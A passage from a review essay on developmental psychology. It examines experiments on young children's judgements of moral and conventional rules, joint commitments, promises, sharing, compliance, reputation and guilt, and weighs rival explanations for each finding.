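The most surprising result was that children usually thought a teacher could not make even a conventional violation okay. Thirty of the children heard a recorded voice ask, whenever they called an act bad, whether it would be okay if the teacher said it was okay. They answered "not okay" 70 per cent of the time for moral violations, 68 per cent for unfairness and 64 per cent for conventional violations. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

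The method may have hidden part of a difference between moral and conventional acts. Children who saw nothing wrong with pyjamas at school were never asked the question about them, and they are the children most likely to have deferred to the teacher. But this can't explain the whole result. Thirty children judging four conventional acts each could have given 120 answers, and the percentages correspond to 104, of which 67 were "not okay". Even if all 16 missing answers had been "okay", 56 per cent would still have been "not okay", compared with 67 per cent for moral acts on the same assumption.

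Some children may also have repeated their previous answer. For a four-year-old who has just called something bad, saying "not okay" again is easier than imagining that her teacher approves of it and reconsidering. If many children did this, they would have given similar answers about all three kinds of violation, whatever they believed about authority.

The study therefore weakens only part of the case that four-year-olds distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They do think hitting is worse than wearing pyjamas to school, but it is much less certain that they think the two rules get their authority from different places. Yucel and colleagues note that an earlier study of four-year-olds, which asked about rules rather than teachers, found the same pattern. The classic finding that most four-year-olds would let a school permit pyjamas may depend on how the interviewer asks.

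These answers also do not fit a simple version of Piaget's account, in which young children defer to adults about rules. A child who thinks wearing pyjamas to school would be wrong even if her teacher allowed it is not deferring to that teacher. She may think the rule is a fact about school, as Piaget's youngest marble players thought the rules of their game were facts about the game, or that only the head teacher or her parents could change it.

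## Feeling bound by joint commitments and promises

The rule against wearing pyjamas to school applies to every pupil, including those who never accepted it, whereas an agreement between two children to carry a bench across the playground binds only those two. Each owes it to the other to keep hold, so if one lets go halfway, the other has a complaint that a child who is just watching doesn't have. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls this kind of tie a joint commitment. Joint commitments are better suited to studying a sense of obligation than daxing is, because Max probably didn't owe anyone a correct move.

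### Two people walking together

Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) point out in *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* that an observer who sees two people walking side by side may not know whether they are walking together until something happens. If one stops to tie his shoes and the other keeps going, they probably aren't together, but they are if the other feels obliged to wait.

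*Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment* (Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello, 2019) summarises Gilbert's account of joint commitment, which uses the example of two people walking together. They have a joint commitment to do so, so each owes it to the other to carry on until both agree to stop. Someone who turns down a side road without a word has broken the commitment and owes the other an explanation or an apology.

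Michael Bratman, another philosopher, explains acting together in terms of individuals' intentions. Each walker intends that the two of them walk together, their plans about pace and route fit together, and both know all this. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to one another, often because each has encouraged the other to rely on him. But he thinks interlocking intentions can be enough for acting together, even without such obligations. Two people could tell each other "no promises, I may turn back at any time" and still walk together. Gilbert could reply that they have only given each other permission in advance to turn back, which they would not need if nothing bound them.

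This disagreement affects what an experiment can show. In Bratman's account, people walking together also wait for each other, because each wants both of them to get there. A child who waits for her partner may likewise just want them both to finish. Staying when she would rather leave, or objecting when her partner leaves without asking, is better evidence that she feels obligated.

Both accounts may require too much of a young child. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) note in *The Sense of Commitment* that the philosophers' strict notion requires common knowledge. One person has to express willingness, the other has to acknowledge it, and each has to know that the other knows. They propose a more minimal sense of commitment, which can arise when people see that others are relying on them.

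### Waiting, repairing and carrying on

Gräfenhain and colleagues tested 36 children aged about three and a half. Half of them accepted a large puppet's invitation, "Will you play with me?", and worked on a puzzle with it. The other half each did a puzzle alone while the puppet did an identical one nearby. The puppet then caused several problems. On the way to fetch some missing blocks, it stopped because its cap had fallen off, and 67 per cent of the children who had agreed to play with it waited or helped, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Later the puppet knocked over a puzzle board. This time, 44 per cent of the partners began to repair the damage before the experimenter noticed it, and none of the other children did.

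Other differences were smaller. When the puppet gave up on tidying, 78 per cent of its partners and 50 per cent of the other children put all the blocks away. With only 18 children in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. When the puppet cheated, 28 per cent of the children in each group told on it.

The fallen board was also the partners' own, so they had a selfish reason to repair it quickly, as Gräfenhain and colleagues acknowledge. Self-interest doesn't explain why they waited when the cap fell off, since a child could fetch a container of blocks by herself. Obedience doesn't explain it either, because the invitation came from the puppet and no adult had told anyone to wait.

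Liking for the puppet is harder to rule out. The puppet had spent three rounds taking turns with its partners, consulting them and saying "We did a good job!", but had ignored the other children. Children may simply wait for a friendlier puppet. The equal rates of tattling are slight evidence against this, since a child who had grown fond of the puppet might protect it. But Gräfenhain and colleagues had expected joint commitment to make children protect it too, so the result is slight evidence against both explanations.

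Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's developing commitments to joint goals*, tested 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half, using pairs of children instead of a puppet. Two children worked an apparatus together, but one got her reward early. She had nothing more to gain, but her partner would get nothing unless she carried on. The older children eagerly carried on, but the younger ones did not, even though a second study confirmed that they understood how the task worked.

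Wanting the reward can't explain why the older children continued, because they already had it. General kindness to an unlucky child doesn't fully explain it either, since they helped less readily in a control condition without collaboration. They may still have continued because they enjoyed the joint work or had come to like their partner through it. The result also fits Bratman's account at least as well as Gilbert's, because a child who intends that both partners get a reward has not finished until both have one.

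### Leaving for a better game

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), a review of research on agreement and moral judgement, describes two experiments on interrupted games that Gräfenhain and colleagues reported in 2009. In one, an adult suddenly stopped playing with a two- or three-year-old. The three-year-olds tried more often to bring the adult back if they had accepted an explicit invitation to play together, but the invitation made no difference for two-year-olds. How children leave a partner is better evidence of obligation, because children who are about to leave can't be acting on a wish to finish together.

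In the other experiment, a second adult enticed three- and four-year-olds away from a game. Many left, but they were more likely to acknowledge leaving if they had agreed to play. They looked at their partner, handed over their tool or, in some cases, apologised. Four-year-olds took longer to leave than three-year-olds whether or not they had agreed, which probably reflects better self-control.

Enjoyment of the original game would explain why children stayed, but not why they said goodbye when they left. They might say goodbye out of fondness or politeness, but children in the comparison group had played near the same kind of partner and said goodbye less often. Obedience is still a possible explanation because the partner was an adult. Children who have said yes to an adult may glance at her before leaving to see whether they are about to get into trouble.

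Kachel and Tomasello (2019) offered children aged three and five a bribe to leave their partner. Those who had made an explicit commitment resisted more often than those who had not. Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues (2023) report in *Should I stay or should I go?* that children also resisted, though less, when the partners had made no agreement and merely depended on each other for their rewards. This fits the minimal account, on which commitment comes in degrees. It also suggests that an explicit agreement has an effect beyond that of dependence. But adults usually set up the agreements in this research, so some of the added effect could come from children's wish to please the adult.

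If commitment depends on thinking of the pair as a "we", hearing the word might strengthen it. Vasil, Provençal and Tomasello (2024), in *Effects of “We”-framing and partner number*, tested this over video calls with 48 two-year-olds and 48 three-year-olds. One or three puppets invited each child to play a dull game of deciding whether to put a block in a box, and talked throughout about what either "we" or "you" were doing. An adult looked in up to four times to offer a more exciting game.

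Vasil and colleagues expected hearing "we" to make three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, stay longer with their partners. They also expected three-year-olds to be more loyal to one partner than to three. Neither prediction held. Three-year-olds left at the first offer in 74 of 88 trials, and the wording made no reliable difference. Two-year-olds left at the first offer in 57 of 85 trials and seemed to stay a little longer after hearing "we", mainly when there were three puppets. But one of the study's model comparisons favoured, by about four to one, a model in which wording had no effect on two-year-olds. The number of partners had no clear effect at either age.

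The adult had told the three-year-olds beforehand to come back "whenever", and they may have taken this as permission. Their disloyalty is therefore not clear evidence against the claim that children of this age feel bound, even though they had all agreed to play. In another study, Vasil and Tomasello (2022) found that three-year-olds more often told a partner they were leaving if the partner had talked about "we". Butler and Walton (2013) found that four- and five-year-olds persisted longer at a difficult task when they believed they were doing it with a partner who was not in the room. The partner's company can't explain this persistence, but the idea of a shared task may have made the work more fun.

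### When the partner lets the child down

A child who feels bound by an agreement should also think it binds her partner. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2018) got pairs of three-year-olds to agree to work together and then arranged for one of them to fail. When this child seemed to refuse to play her part, her partner often protested, saying things like "No, you can't do it like that!" If the child seemed not to know how the apparatus worked, her partner often taught her instead. Children did not protest when the apparatus broke by accident.

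Frustration at losing the reward can't explain this pattern, because the work failed in all three cases. The teaching also shows that children can tell help from reproach, so their protest in this situation is less likely to be only advice. But the partner who refused was also the only one who deliberately defied the adult's arrangement, so children could have been objecting to disobedience.

Kachel and colleagues removed this difference in an experiment on permission, with 72 children aged about three and a half and 72 aged about five and a half. A child and a puppet collected beads for bracelets from an apparatus. One player could get single beads from its small cylinders, but emptying a large cylinder, which held ten beads, took two players. An adult had the pair agree to play together by saying "Okay" and giving a high five, then left the room. As the child held up a large cylinder, the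 puppet walked out. It either said nothing, announced that it had forgotten something and had to go, or gave the same reason and asked whether that was okay. The adult later asked the child whether to scold the puppet.

| | Puppet leaves without a word | Puppet says it has to go | Puppet asks, and the child agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds who protested | 83% | 38% | 8% |
| Five-year-olds who protested | 42% | 17% | 8% |
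| Three-year-olds who wanted it scolded | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Five-year-olds who wanted it scolded | 75% | 58% | 17% |

This experiment deals with the rival explanations better than any other in this line of research. The child lost the same partner and the same beads in all three conditions, so the loss can't explain the differences. The adult never gave the puppet permission to go, so it disobeyed her equally each time. The way the puppet left also didn't affect how many beads children gave it, or their choice when the adult asked whom they wanted to play with next time. If its rudeness had simply made them dislike it, they should have been keener to replace it.

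The results for asking permission are less secure, because a child who has just said "okay" is unlikely to protest. The researchers also excluded six children who refused permission. If we count those refusals as protests, the protest rate after a request rises to 15 per cent of the three-year-olds (4 of 26) and 21 per cent of the five-year-olds (6 of 28). Both figures are still well below the rates for leaving without a word, but five-year-olds would no longer object less to a request than to an announcement. The children's answers about scolding are better evidence that they distinguish asking from announcing. By the end, they judged a puppet that had announced its departure about as harshly as one that had said nothing, and were much more lenient towards one they had allowed to leave. This fits Gilbert's account, in which a partner who agrees to end a commitment gives up her grounds for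 complaint.

Only two of the protests used the language of rules. Most were remarks such as "But I can't do it alone", so the argument, as with daxing, has to rely on the comparison between conditions. Kachel and colleagues were surprised that three-year-olds protested more than five-year-olds. They doubt that younger children find commitments more binding and suggest that older children assume a partner who leaves has a good reason.

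### Whether a good reason excuses leaving

Some reasons for leaving a joint activity seem to make permission unnecessary. If a doctor out walking with a friend leaves at once to treat a man who has collapsed, it would be strange for the friend to hold it against her. Bonalumi and colleagues tested whether 60 English three-year-olds accept such reasons. Each child and a puppet partner had to push tubes through a box together to get stickers. Before they finished, a second puppet appeared at the door and either invited the partner to a room full of colourful balls or asked for help with a hurt finger. The partner then asked the child, "What shall I do?"

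Children protested in 52 per cent of the trials and released their partner in 32 per cent, and the reason for leaving made no reliable difference. Unexpectedly, children who had justified their choices better in an earlier task were less willing to let the puppet go and help. Bonalumi and colleagues speculate that children who argue well may be used to getting their way.

Nobody had made an explicit agreement in this game, so the children may not have thought the puppet had a commitment to be released from. Some did say things like "You should actually stay here", although no adult had used such language with them. But the partners needed each other in every condition, and a plain wish for the last stickers would explain much of the protest.

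Experiments with explicit promises have had mixed results. Li, Tucker and Tomasello (2022) found that three- and five-year-olds thought it less wrong to break a promise to help someone than for fun, but the reason did not affect how much they liked the promise-breaker. Kanngiesser, Mammen and Tomasello (2021) found that three- and five-year-olds kept their own promises whatever reason they had to break them. When the children chose an ending for a story about other people, five-year-olds let a character break a promise more often for a moral reason than for a selfish one, while three-year-olds did the opposite. Three-year-olds seem to understand that a commitment is binding before they have a settled view of which reasons can override it.

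### Holding others to a promise

In Gräfenhain's and Hamann's studies, the partners both agreed to work together and did so, and either could have made them feel committed. Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017) isolated the effect of a spoken commitment in *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises* by keeping the task the same and varying only whether anyone made a promise.

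In their first experiment, 40 three-year-olds and 40 five-year-olds helped a puppet pull in stickers that only the puppet could reach. The puppet promised half of the children an equal share of the stickers and just asked the rest for help. It then announced that it would keep all the stickers. Three-year-olds protested in 40 per cent of the trials after a promise and 42 per cent without one. The figures for five-year-olds were 47 and 33 per cent, which is not a reliable difference.

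The two groups did differ in what they said. A quarter of the three-year-olds and half of the five-year-olds who had heard the promise cited it at least once, for example by saying "You promised it to me". Nobody in the other group did, but those children had no promise to cite. The experiment shows that some three-year-olds already use a broken promise as grounds for complaint, but not that they mind it more than ordinary stinginess. A child who wants stickers may use any argument available.

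### Keeping one's own promises

Children's own promises are a stronger test, because keeping one can mean giving something up. In a second experiment by Kanngiesser and colleagues, an adult pretended to spill a bucket of shredded paper, asked the child to help clean it up, and then had to leave. She asked half of the 79 children (aged three and five) to promise to keep cleaning, and told the others only that she would be back soon. A second adult played with a marble run for the next minute, at first with her back to the child, and finally asked whether the child wanted to play. Children who had promised kept at the task longer, although the difference narrowly missed significance among three-year-olds alone.

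Children who promised might have cleaned for longer only because the questions leading up to the promise kept the task in their minds. So in a further experiment with 80 children, the adult either asked for a promise or gave a reminder, "There is something to clean here". Promising again kept children cleaning for longer, this time reliably at both ages. While the marble run tempted them, 21 of the 40 children who had promised mentioned what they were doing or had to do, mostly in words like "I have to clean this", compared with 6 of the 40 who had heard the reminder.

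The word "promise" seems to matter less than agreeing to do the task. When an adult asked other children only "Could you maybe do it?", they cleaned for about as long as those who had promised, though fewer of them talked about having to do it.

Enjoyment is an unlikely explanation, since cleaning was tedious and the marble run was more fun. Children in both groups had cleaned with the same adult, so liking her can't explain the difference either. Obedience might explain it, because asking for a promise makes the adult's wishes clearer to a child than remarking on the mess does, and the adult was coming back to see the carpet. Kanngiesser and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether children preferred to keep their word, disliked disappointing people, or feared their disapproval.

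Promises to behave well have less effect on young children. Heyman and colleagues (2015) found that Chinese five-year-olds cheated less in a game after promising not to than after a reminder of the rules, but promising made no difference to four-year-olds. In an experiment by Talwar and colleagues (2002), 47 per cent of three-year-olds lied about a misdeed after promising to tell the truth, compared with 50 per cent after only discussing truth-telling. This may be because cheating or hiding a misdeed tempts a child more than a marble run does. Children also act on promises long before they can explain them. In interviews, they hold speakers responsible for keeping their promises only from about the age of seven.

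### Agreements that nobody checks

In *From what I want to do to what we decided to do*, Winter and Tomasello (2024) tried to minimise the adult's influence. They tested 160 children in Leipzig, aged three and five. Each child learned to work a machine that gave out one kind of sticker from its blue side and another from its green side. She shared the game with one or three children from another nursery, who appeared to be on a video call but were recordings. Only one marble was left for the machine. After the child named her favourite side, the others always chose the opposite one.

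The experimenter then shrugged and suggested the side the others wanted. In one condition, the other children agreed and the child did too, with a prompt from the experimenter if necessary. In the control condition, nobody responded and the experimenter moved on. After the call ended, the experimenter left the room and the child put in the marble alone.

Five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, chose the side their peers preferred more often if they had agreed to it. As in the study of "we" language, it made no difference whether the child had dealt with one peer or three. Conformity can't explain the five-year-olds' choices, because children in the control condition had heard the same preference from the same peers. They had also heard the same suggestion from the experimenter, so a wish to follow it isn't enough to explain the choices either. The five-year-olds had wanted the other stickers,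 so they were not simply doing what they enjoyed.

The machine always released the stickers from the side the child had not chosen, so children who kept the agreement got the kind they had originally wanted. They still tended to complain more than children who had picked the others' side without agreeing to it, although this difference fell just short of significance. Children who had broken the agreement complained less about the mistake than children who had followed their own preference without agreeing to anything. Either they were relieved that the others would get their stickers after all, or they felt in no position to object.

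The test was not fully private, because the experimenter had said that she would bring the other children their stickers in an envelope, so each child could expect the others to find out what she had done. Agreeing aloud might also have made her curious about the stickers that the others preferred. Winter and Tomasello mention both possibilities, but the complaints count against the idea that agreeing had changed what children wanted. A child who had come to prefer the others' stickers would complain on getting her old favourites, but one who had gone back on the agreement should have been no less annoyed than anyone else.

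Three-year-olds wait for partners, protest when they leave and keep cleaning after a promise, so it is surprising that an agreement had no effect on them here. Winter and Tomasello suggest that they could not yet hold back their own wish, or that they saw the situation as "I want this but they want that" rather than as something "we" had decided. The task also gave them less support, because they had competing wishes and nothing to do together, whereas in most of the earlier experiments the child and her partner were working towards the same thing. A three-year-old may keep an agreement while she has a partner beside her or a job to do, but not once the screen goes blank.

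## How shared standards come to regulate a child's own conduct

A three-year-old who drops an agreement once the video call ends may still complain when someone else breaks one. She gives up little by complaining, but keeping the agreement would mean giving up the stickers she wanted. A child can therefore hold others to a rule without following it herself, so early protest doesn't show when norms begin to govern children's own conduct.

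### Children who say they should share and don't

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won’t*, measured this gap with 102 children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science. Each child received four scented stickers. Fifty-eight could give some to a child who would visit later, and afterwards said how many another child in the same position should give. The other 44 only answered questions about how many stickers they themselves should share and how many they thought an earlier visitor had shared with them.

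| Average number of stickers, out of four | Aged 3–4 | Aged 5–6 | Aged 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children gave away | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Children said they themselves should give | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Children said another child should give | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Children guessed another child had given | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |

Children of every age thought it right to give about half. Among those who had a real choice, 70 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds gave less than they said another child should, compared with 58 per cent of the five- and six-year-olds and 24 per cent of the oldest group. The 70 per cent figure comes from only about ten children.

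The younger children applied the norm to themselves, saying that they too should share equally. They also did not seem to expect others to be mean, although their guesses that others would be generous may have been wishful thinking about stickers they hoped to get.

Young children don't seem to intend to share equally and then fail through weak willpower. Smith and colleagues gave the children who shared a test of self-control in which they had to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. Children who did well shared a little more (a correlation of .26), but the link disappeared once the researchers took age into account. They then asked another 59 children to predict how many stickers they would give. The youngest group predicted 0.94 on average, the middle group 1.37 and the oldest 2.09, so the younger children expected to keep more than half.

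Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm at three but give it more weight as they get older. The reasons children gave for their choices after sharing fit this conclusion. Fairness or kindness accounted for 20 per cent of codable reasons in the youngest group, 47 per cent in the next and 81 per cent in the oldest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a child who has just kept everything is unlikely to say that she did it to be fair. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, children may have come up with their reasons afterwards.

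Alternatively, as Friedrich and Schmidt point out, children who say they should share may only know what adults expect of them. If so, the younger children had not yet accepted the standard they failed to meet.

The age at which the gap closes also depends on the situation. Most of the five-year-olds in Friedrich and Schmidt's experiment shared equally after agreeing on a sharing rule and seeing a puppet follow it, whereas children of about that age in Boston gave away little more than a quarter of their stickers. The five-year-olds had agreed to the rule, seen the puppet's example, and seen photographs of the children who stood to get nothing, and any of these may have made the difference. The gap may also reopen after age eight. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which adults may have made less generous offers than teenagers.

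### Controlling actions and controlling decisions

Self-control tests like the sun and moon test measure whether a child can hold back a response. To regulate herself by a norm, a child must also notice when what she has decided to do falls short of it. Tomasello separates these two abilities in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*. Executive processes regulate action and attention, while metacognitive processes regulate the executive processes.

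Suppose Lena, who is four, has agreed to carry a bench across the playground with Tom. Halfway there, she sees that her favourite swing is free. Without executive control, she could only pursue goals, and the swing would either draw her away or not. With executive control, she can imagine both arriving with the bench and being on the swing, and choose between them. If she chooses the bench, she has to suppress the urge to run and turn her attention back to the path. But executive control doesn't give her a reason to choose the bench, since she would be using it just as well if she worked out how to reach the swing before anybody else.

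Metacognitive control lets Lena reconsider her choice. She may decide to run, then notice that she forgot to consider whether Tom could manage alone, and change her mind.

Both kinds of control also operate in shared agency. On the executive level, Lena and Tom keep track of where the other is looking and going, so she slows down when he does. On the metacognitive level, they can coordinate their decisions and reasons. Tom might say, "You have to hold it, we said we'd do it together", which appeals to their agreement and not just to his wishes. Lena can also judge her decision by that agreement before he says anything. Her conduct involves a norm only at this point, since everything she did earlier could have served any goal.

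Tomasello proposes that executive control emerges at 9 to 12 months, when infants also begin joint activities with adults. The best-known evidence comes from a hiding game. An eight-month-old who has found a toy under one cloth often looks there again, even after watching someone put it under a second cloth. By about 11 months, infants search under the second cloth. Until about the same age, they also reach straight for a toy behind a glass barrier and hit the glass instead of reaching around it.

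Tomasello places the emergence of metacognitive control at three to four years. In one task, children sort cards by colour and then sort the same cards by shape. They do very badly at two and a half but quite well at three to three and a half, if the task is simple enough. O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether children reconsider a decision. Children chose the place where they thought the best reward was and then saw evidence that it might be somewhere else. Five-year-olds checked their first choice again, but three-year-olds didn't. When a peer chose a different place, however, even three-year-olds checked. He takes this as a sign that young children reflect on their decisions especially when other people see things differently.

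These experiments concern choices and beliefs, and none requires a child to follow a norm when she would rather do something else. Tomasello himself says his model doesn't focus on rules. The proposed boundary at age three is also hard to test. Two-year-olds sometimes ask for help or look for more information when they are unsure, and other researchers have interpreted this as metacognition. Tomasello replies that these children are monitoring a feeling of uncertainty, not their own thinking. He may be right, but a critic could reasonably ask what a two-year-old would have to do to provide evidence against his claim.

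Even if the ages are right, they leave several years unexplained. Children who can judge their decisions by a shared standard at four should be able to see that keeping three stickers is unfair. The children in Boston apparently did see this, but they still planned to keep the stickers.

### Willing and grudging compliance

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska distinguished two kinds of compliance in children. In committed compliance, a child adopts her mother's aim as her own and carries on without prompting. In situational compliance, she cooperates half-heartedly and stops when her mother stops insisting.

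Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa, most of whom came to the laboratory at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. Mothers asked them to put away a large pile of toys, a tedious task, and told them not to touch some attractive toys on a low shelf. Observers scored the children's behaviour in half-minute segments. A child showed committed compliance if, for example, she moved from one pile to the next without prompting, or looked at the forbidden toys and said "no touch". She showed situational compliance if she tidied only when her mother stepped in, or left the shelf when told to but soon went back.

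| Share of scored segments | 14 months | 22 months | 33 months | 45 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying, committed | 14% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| Tidying, situational | 14% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Forbidden toys, committed | 40% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Forbidden toys, situational | 9% | 9% | 4% | 4% |

Children found it much easier to leave the toys alone than to tidy up. In Iowa, both situational and committed compliance became more common in tidying, which doesn't fit a simple sequence of stages. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, a study using data on 1,364 American children, instead describes development as a progression from situational to committed compliance.

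### What children do when their mothers leave

Kochanska and colleagues also tested which children would follow the rules when left alone. At 33 and 45 months, the mother asked her child to finish tidying and went into the next room for five minutes. At all four ages, she also left the child alone for eight minutes with the forbidden toys and a dull sorting task. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the toys and left.

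Committed compliance modestly predicted this unsupervised behaviour. Children who showed more of it around the forbidden toys at 22 months were more likely to leave them alone at 33 months (a correlation of .36) and at 45 months (.22). These correlations account for about 13 and 5 per cent of the differences between children, respectively. The correlations for committed compliance at 14 months were weaker (.17 to .19) and not statistically significant. For tidying, committed compliance at 33 months had a correlation of .28 with working alone a year later.

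Situational compliance never significantly predicted better conduct when children were alone, and around the age of one it predicted slightly worse later conduct with the forbidden toys. Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig (1995), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, had already found that toddlers' committed compliance, but not their situational compliance, predicted how well they followed rules at preschool age. This contrast matters more than the size of the correlations, because both kinds of compliance satisfy the mother in the moment. If children were only learning to do as they were told, we would expect both to predict what they did later.

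Kochanska and colleagues suggest that committed compliance resolves a conflict between wanting to cooperate and wanting to be independent. A toddler who has made her mother's aim her own can do what her mother wants without feeling that she has given in.

The results fit this idea only in part. A child who had taken over her mother's aims in general should have done well at both tasks, but after 14 months, children who showed committed compliance when tidying were no more likely than others to show it around the forbidden toys. Children's behaviour when alone was also mostly specific to the task. Kochanska and colleagues found that children's interest in the forbidden toys did not explain the link between committed compliance and behaviour when alone. They had no similar check for tidying, which some children may have minded less than others.

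Fear is a bigger problem. The researchers measured it by how children reacted to strange masks and to rooms full of odd objects. Children who were more fearful at 22 months showed more committed compliance around the forbidden toys at 22, 33 and 45 months (correlations of .38, .39 and .25), but not in tidying. A frightened child might well look at a toy, say "no touch" and turn away, which is what observers scored as commitment. Being wary of a strange mask isn't the same as fearing a scolding. Still, Kochanska and colleagues showed that mothers' use of force did not explain the link between committed compliance and how children behaved when alone, but they did not show the same for children's fearfulness.

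Self-control also mattered more for forbidden toys than for tidying, which may help explain why it did so little for sharing in Boston. *Inhibitory Control in Young Children and Its Role in Emerging Internalization* found that children who were better at holding back a response followed rules better when alone. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* (Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues, 2013) found a similar link using mothers' reports on 82 German children. But a child can keep her stickers by doing nothing. Giving them away is more like tidying, because she has to do something she would rather not do.

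Some evidence suggests that committed compliance isn't tied to one person. In the Iowa study, children who showed more of it with their mothers at 33 months cooperated slightly better with the experimenter (a correlation of .23). In *Toddlers' self-regulated compliance to mothers, caregivers, and fathers*, Feldman observed 90 toddlers and found that those who complied willingly with their mother, caregiver or father also tended to do so with the other two. This makes it less likely that toddlers are responding only to one parent's rewards and threats, though most adults in a toddler's life praise and scold for much the same things.

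### When another child is watching

Comparing similar children alone and in company is a more direct way to find out how much their conduct depends on an audience. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tested 96 five-year-olds, half on stealing and half on helping. In the stealing task, a child had to fill five places on a sheet with matching stickers but received only four. The missing sticker was on another sheet, which belonged to a child who would come later. In the helping task, the child received an extra sticker that she could keep or leave for the next child, who lacked one.

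The experimenter then left half the children alone and the others sitting near a slightly older child from another group at their nursery, who watched them while listening to an audiobook. Children stole the star in 24 per cent of trials when alone and in 4 per cent when watched. They helped in 11 per cent when alone and in 28 per cent when watched. The difference in helping was not statistically significant, even on a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach.

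Using another child as the watcher was a good choice, because an adult might have made the children think of punishment. The result suggests that five-year-olds care what their peers think of them, although a peer could also tell an adult what they did. In a similar experiment, fourteen chimpanzees stole about as often when a dominant male was watching as when he wasn't, and the same was true of helping.

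Even younger children may respond to signs of an audience. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing pictures of eyes, although children don't talk about their reputations in interviews until about age eight.

Being watched can't fully explain the five-year-olds' honesty, because they left the star alone in about three-quarters of the trials in which nobody was watching. But they still risked being caught, since the experimenter came back soon after they had placed their stickers and could easily have noticed a star missing from the other sheet.

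Concern for reputation can also influence children when they are alone. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, earlier research found that five-year-olds cheated less in a guessing game if someone had told them that they had a good reputation, even though nobody was watching. They may have wanted to keep deserving it. By then, concern for reputation is hard to separate from acceptance of the standard, because a child who wants to be as honest as others think she is has a reason to be honest in private.

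### Guilt and repair

How children respond to a mishap provides a different kind of evidence. A child who feels guilty about harming someone should want to put it right, but she might also help out of sympathy or because she likes things to be in order. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016), in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, separated these motives in an experiment with 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. Either the child or another person caused a mishap, which either harmed someone or harmed nobody. According to The Atlantic, the damage was to a researcher's tower.

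Two-year-olds did more to repair damage when it had harmed someone, whoever had caused it, as we would expect if they were acting out of sympathy. Three-year-olds did the most when they had caused the damage themselves and it had harmed someone, which is what we would expect of guilt. If they had just wanted to undo their own mishaps, it should not have mattered whether anyone was harmed.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) then asked whether children cared who repaired the damage. They measured the pupils of 128 two- and three-year-olds, since pupils widen when a person is aroused. According to Vaish (2018), in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, three-year-olds who had caused the damage relaxed when they could repair it themselves but stayed aroused if someone else did. Those who had not caused it relaxed in both cases. Two-year-olds showed the same pattern more weakly.

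Sympathy can't explain this difference, because the victim got the same help either way. Vaish thinks children who have caused harm want to mend the relationship, so another person's help isn't enough. But a child who feared blame might also stay tense while someone else cleaned up, because she would still have caused the harm and had no chance to make up for it. Making amends also tends to placate people. Five-year-olds prefer a wrongdoer who shows remorse to one who doesn't, and four-year-olds do too if the wrongdoer says "sorry".

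Guilt over harm is also narrower than answering to norms in general. Children in these experiments caused damage by accident, so they had not chosen to defy a rule. Their distress suggests that they felt responsible for what happened to another person. It is much less clear that a three-year-old who daxed wrongly by herself would feel anything similar.

### Fear, reputation, habit or acceptance

According to the meta-analysis *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, it can be hard to judge why a child complies. The experiments on sharing, tidying, forbidden toys, stealing and repair each make some explanations less likely, but none separates acceptance of a standard from every other motive.

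To test whether children follow a rule because they fear sanctions, a researcher has to make breaking it undetectable. Sending the adult out of the room isn't enough, because a mother who comes back to a floor covered in toys knows that her child didn't tidy up. Touching a forbidden toy leaves less of a trace, but a toddler may still think her mother could find out. It would help to convince some children that nobody will ever know and others that somebody will check.

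Concern for reputation is harder to remove from an experiment, because children can care about their reputation even without an audience. Researchers can at least vary who might learn of the act. A child who fears punishment should be most careful when an adult who can punish her is watching, while one who cares about her reputation should also be careful in front of a peer whose approval she wants.

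Unfamiliar rules, like those of daxing, help to rule out habit as the reason a child complies. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes a game in which children aged four and a half had to guess which toy animals were hidden under scarves. The rules allowed them to touch the scarves with only one fingertip, and they could not win without cheating. The experimenter left them alone with the game for three minutes. A child who kept to one fingertip was unlikely to be following a habit specific to that rule, but she might still have had a general habit of doing what adults say.

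Children who accept a standard should correct themselves as well as show restraint. Kochanska and colleagues recorded when children alone with the forbidden toys began to touch one and then stopped themselves. Stopping themselves seems closer to self-regulation by a norm than staying away from the shelf, but it did not correlate with the other signs of good conduct at any of the four ages. The scores that committed compliance predicted therefore mostly reflect how long children held out and how little they played with the toys.

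A better test would be whether children correct a mistake when nobody is watching. Suppose a child alone in a room finds she has accidentally put another child's sticker on her own sheet. Nobody saw it happen, the other child won't miss it, and putting it back means losing a sticker she likes. If she has good reason to believe that nobody will find out, fear gives her little reason to return it. A habit of leaving other people's things alone wouldn't explain returning something she already has. She might return it out of sympathy, so researchers should tell some children that the other child has plenty of stickers and won't mind. If some of those children still put it back, it would be hard to explain why without supposing that they thought it was the right thing to do.

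## Whether obligation begins in acting together

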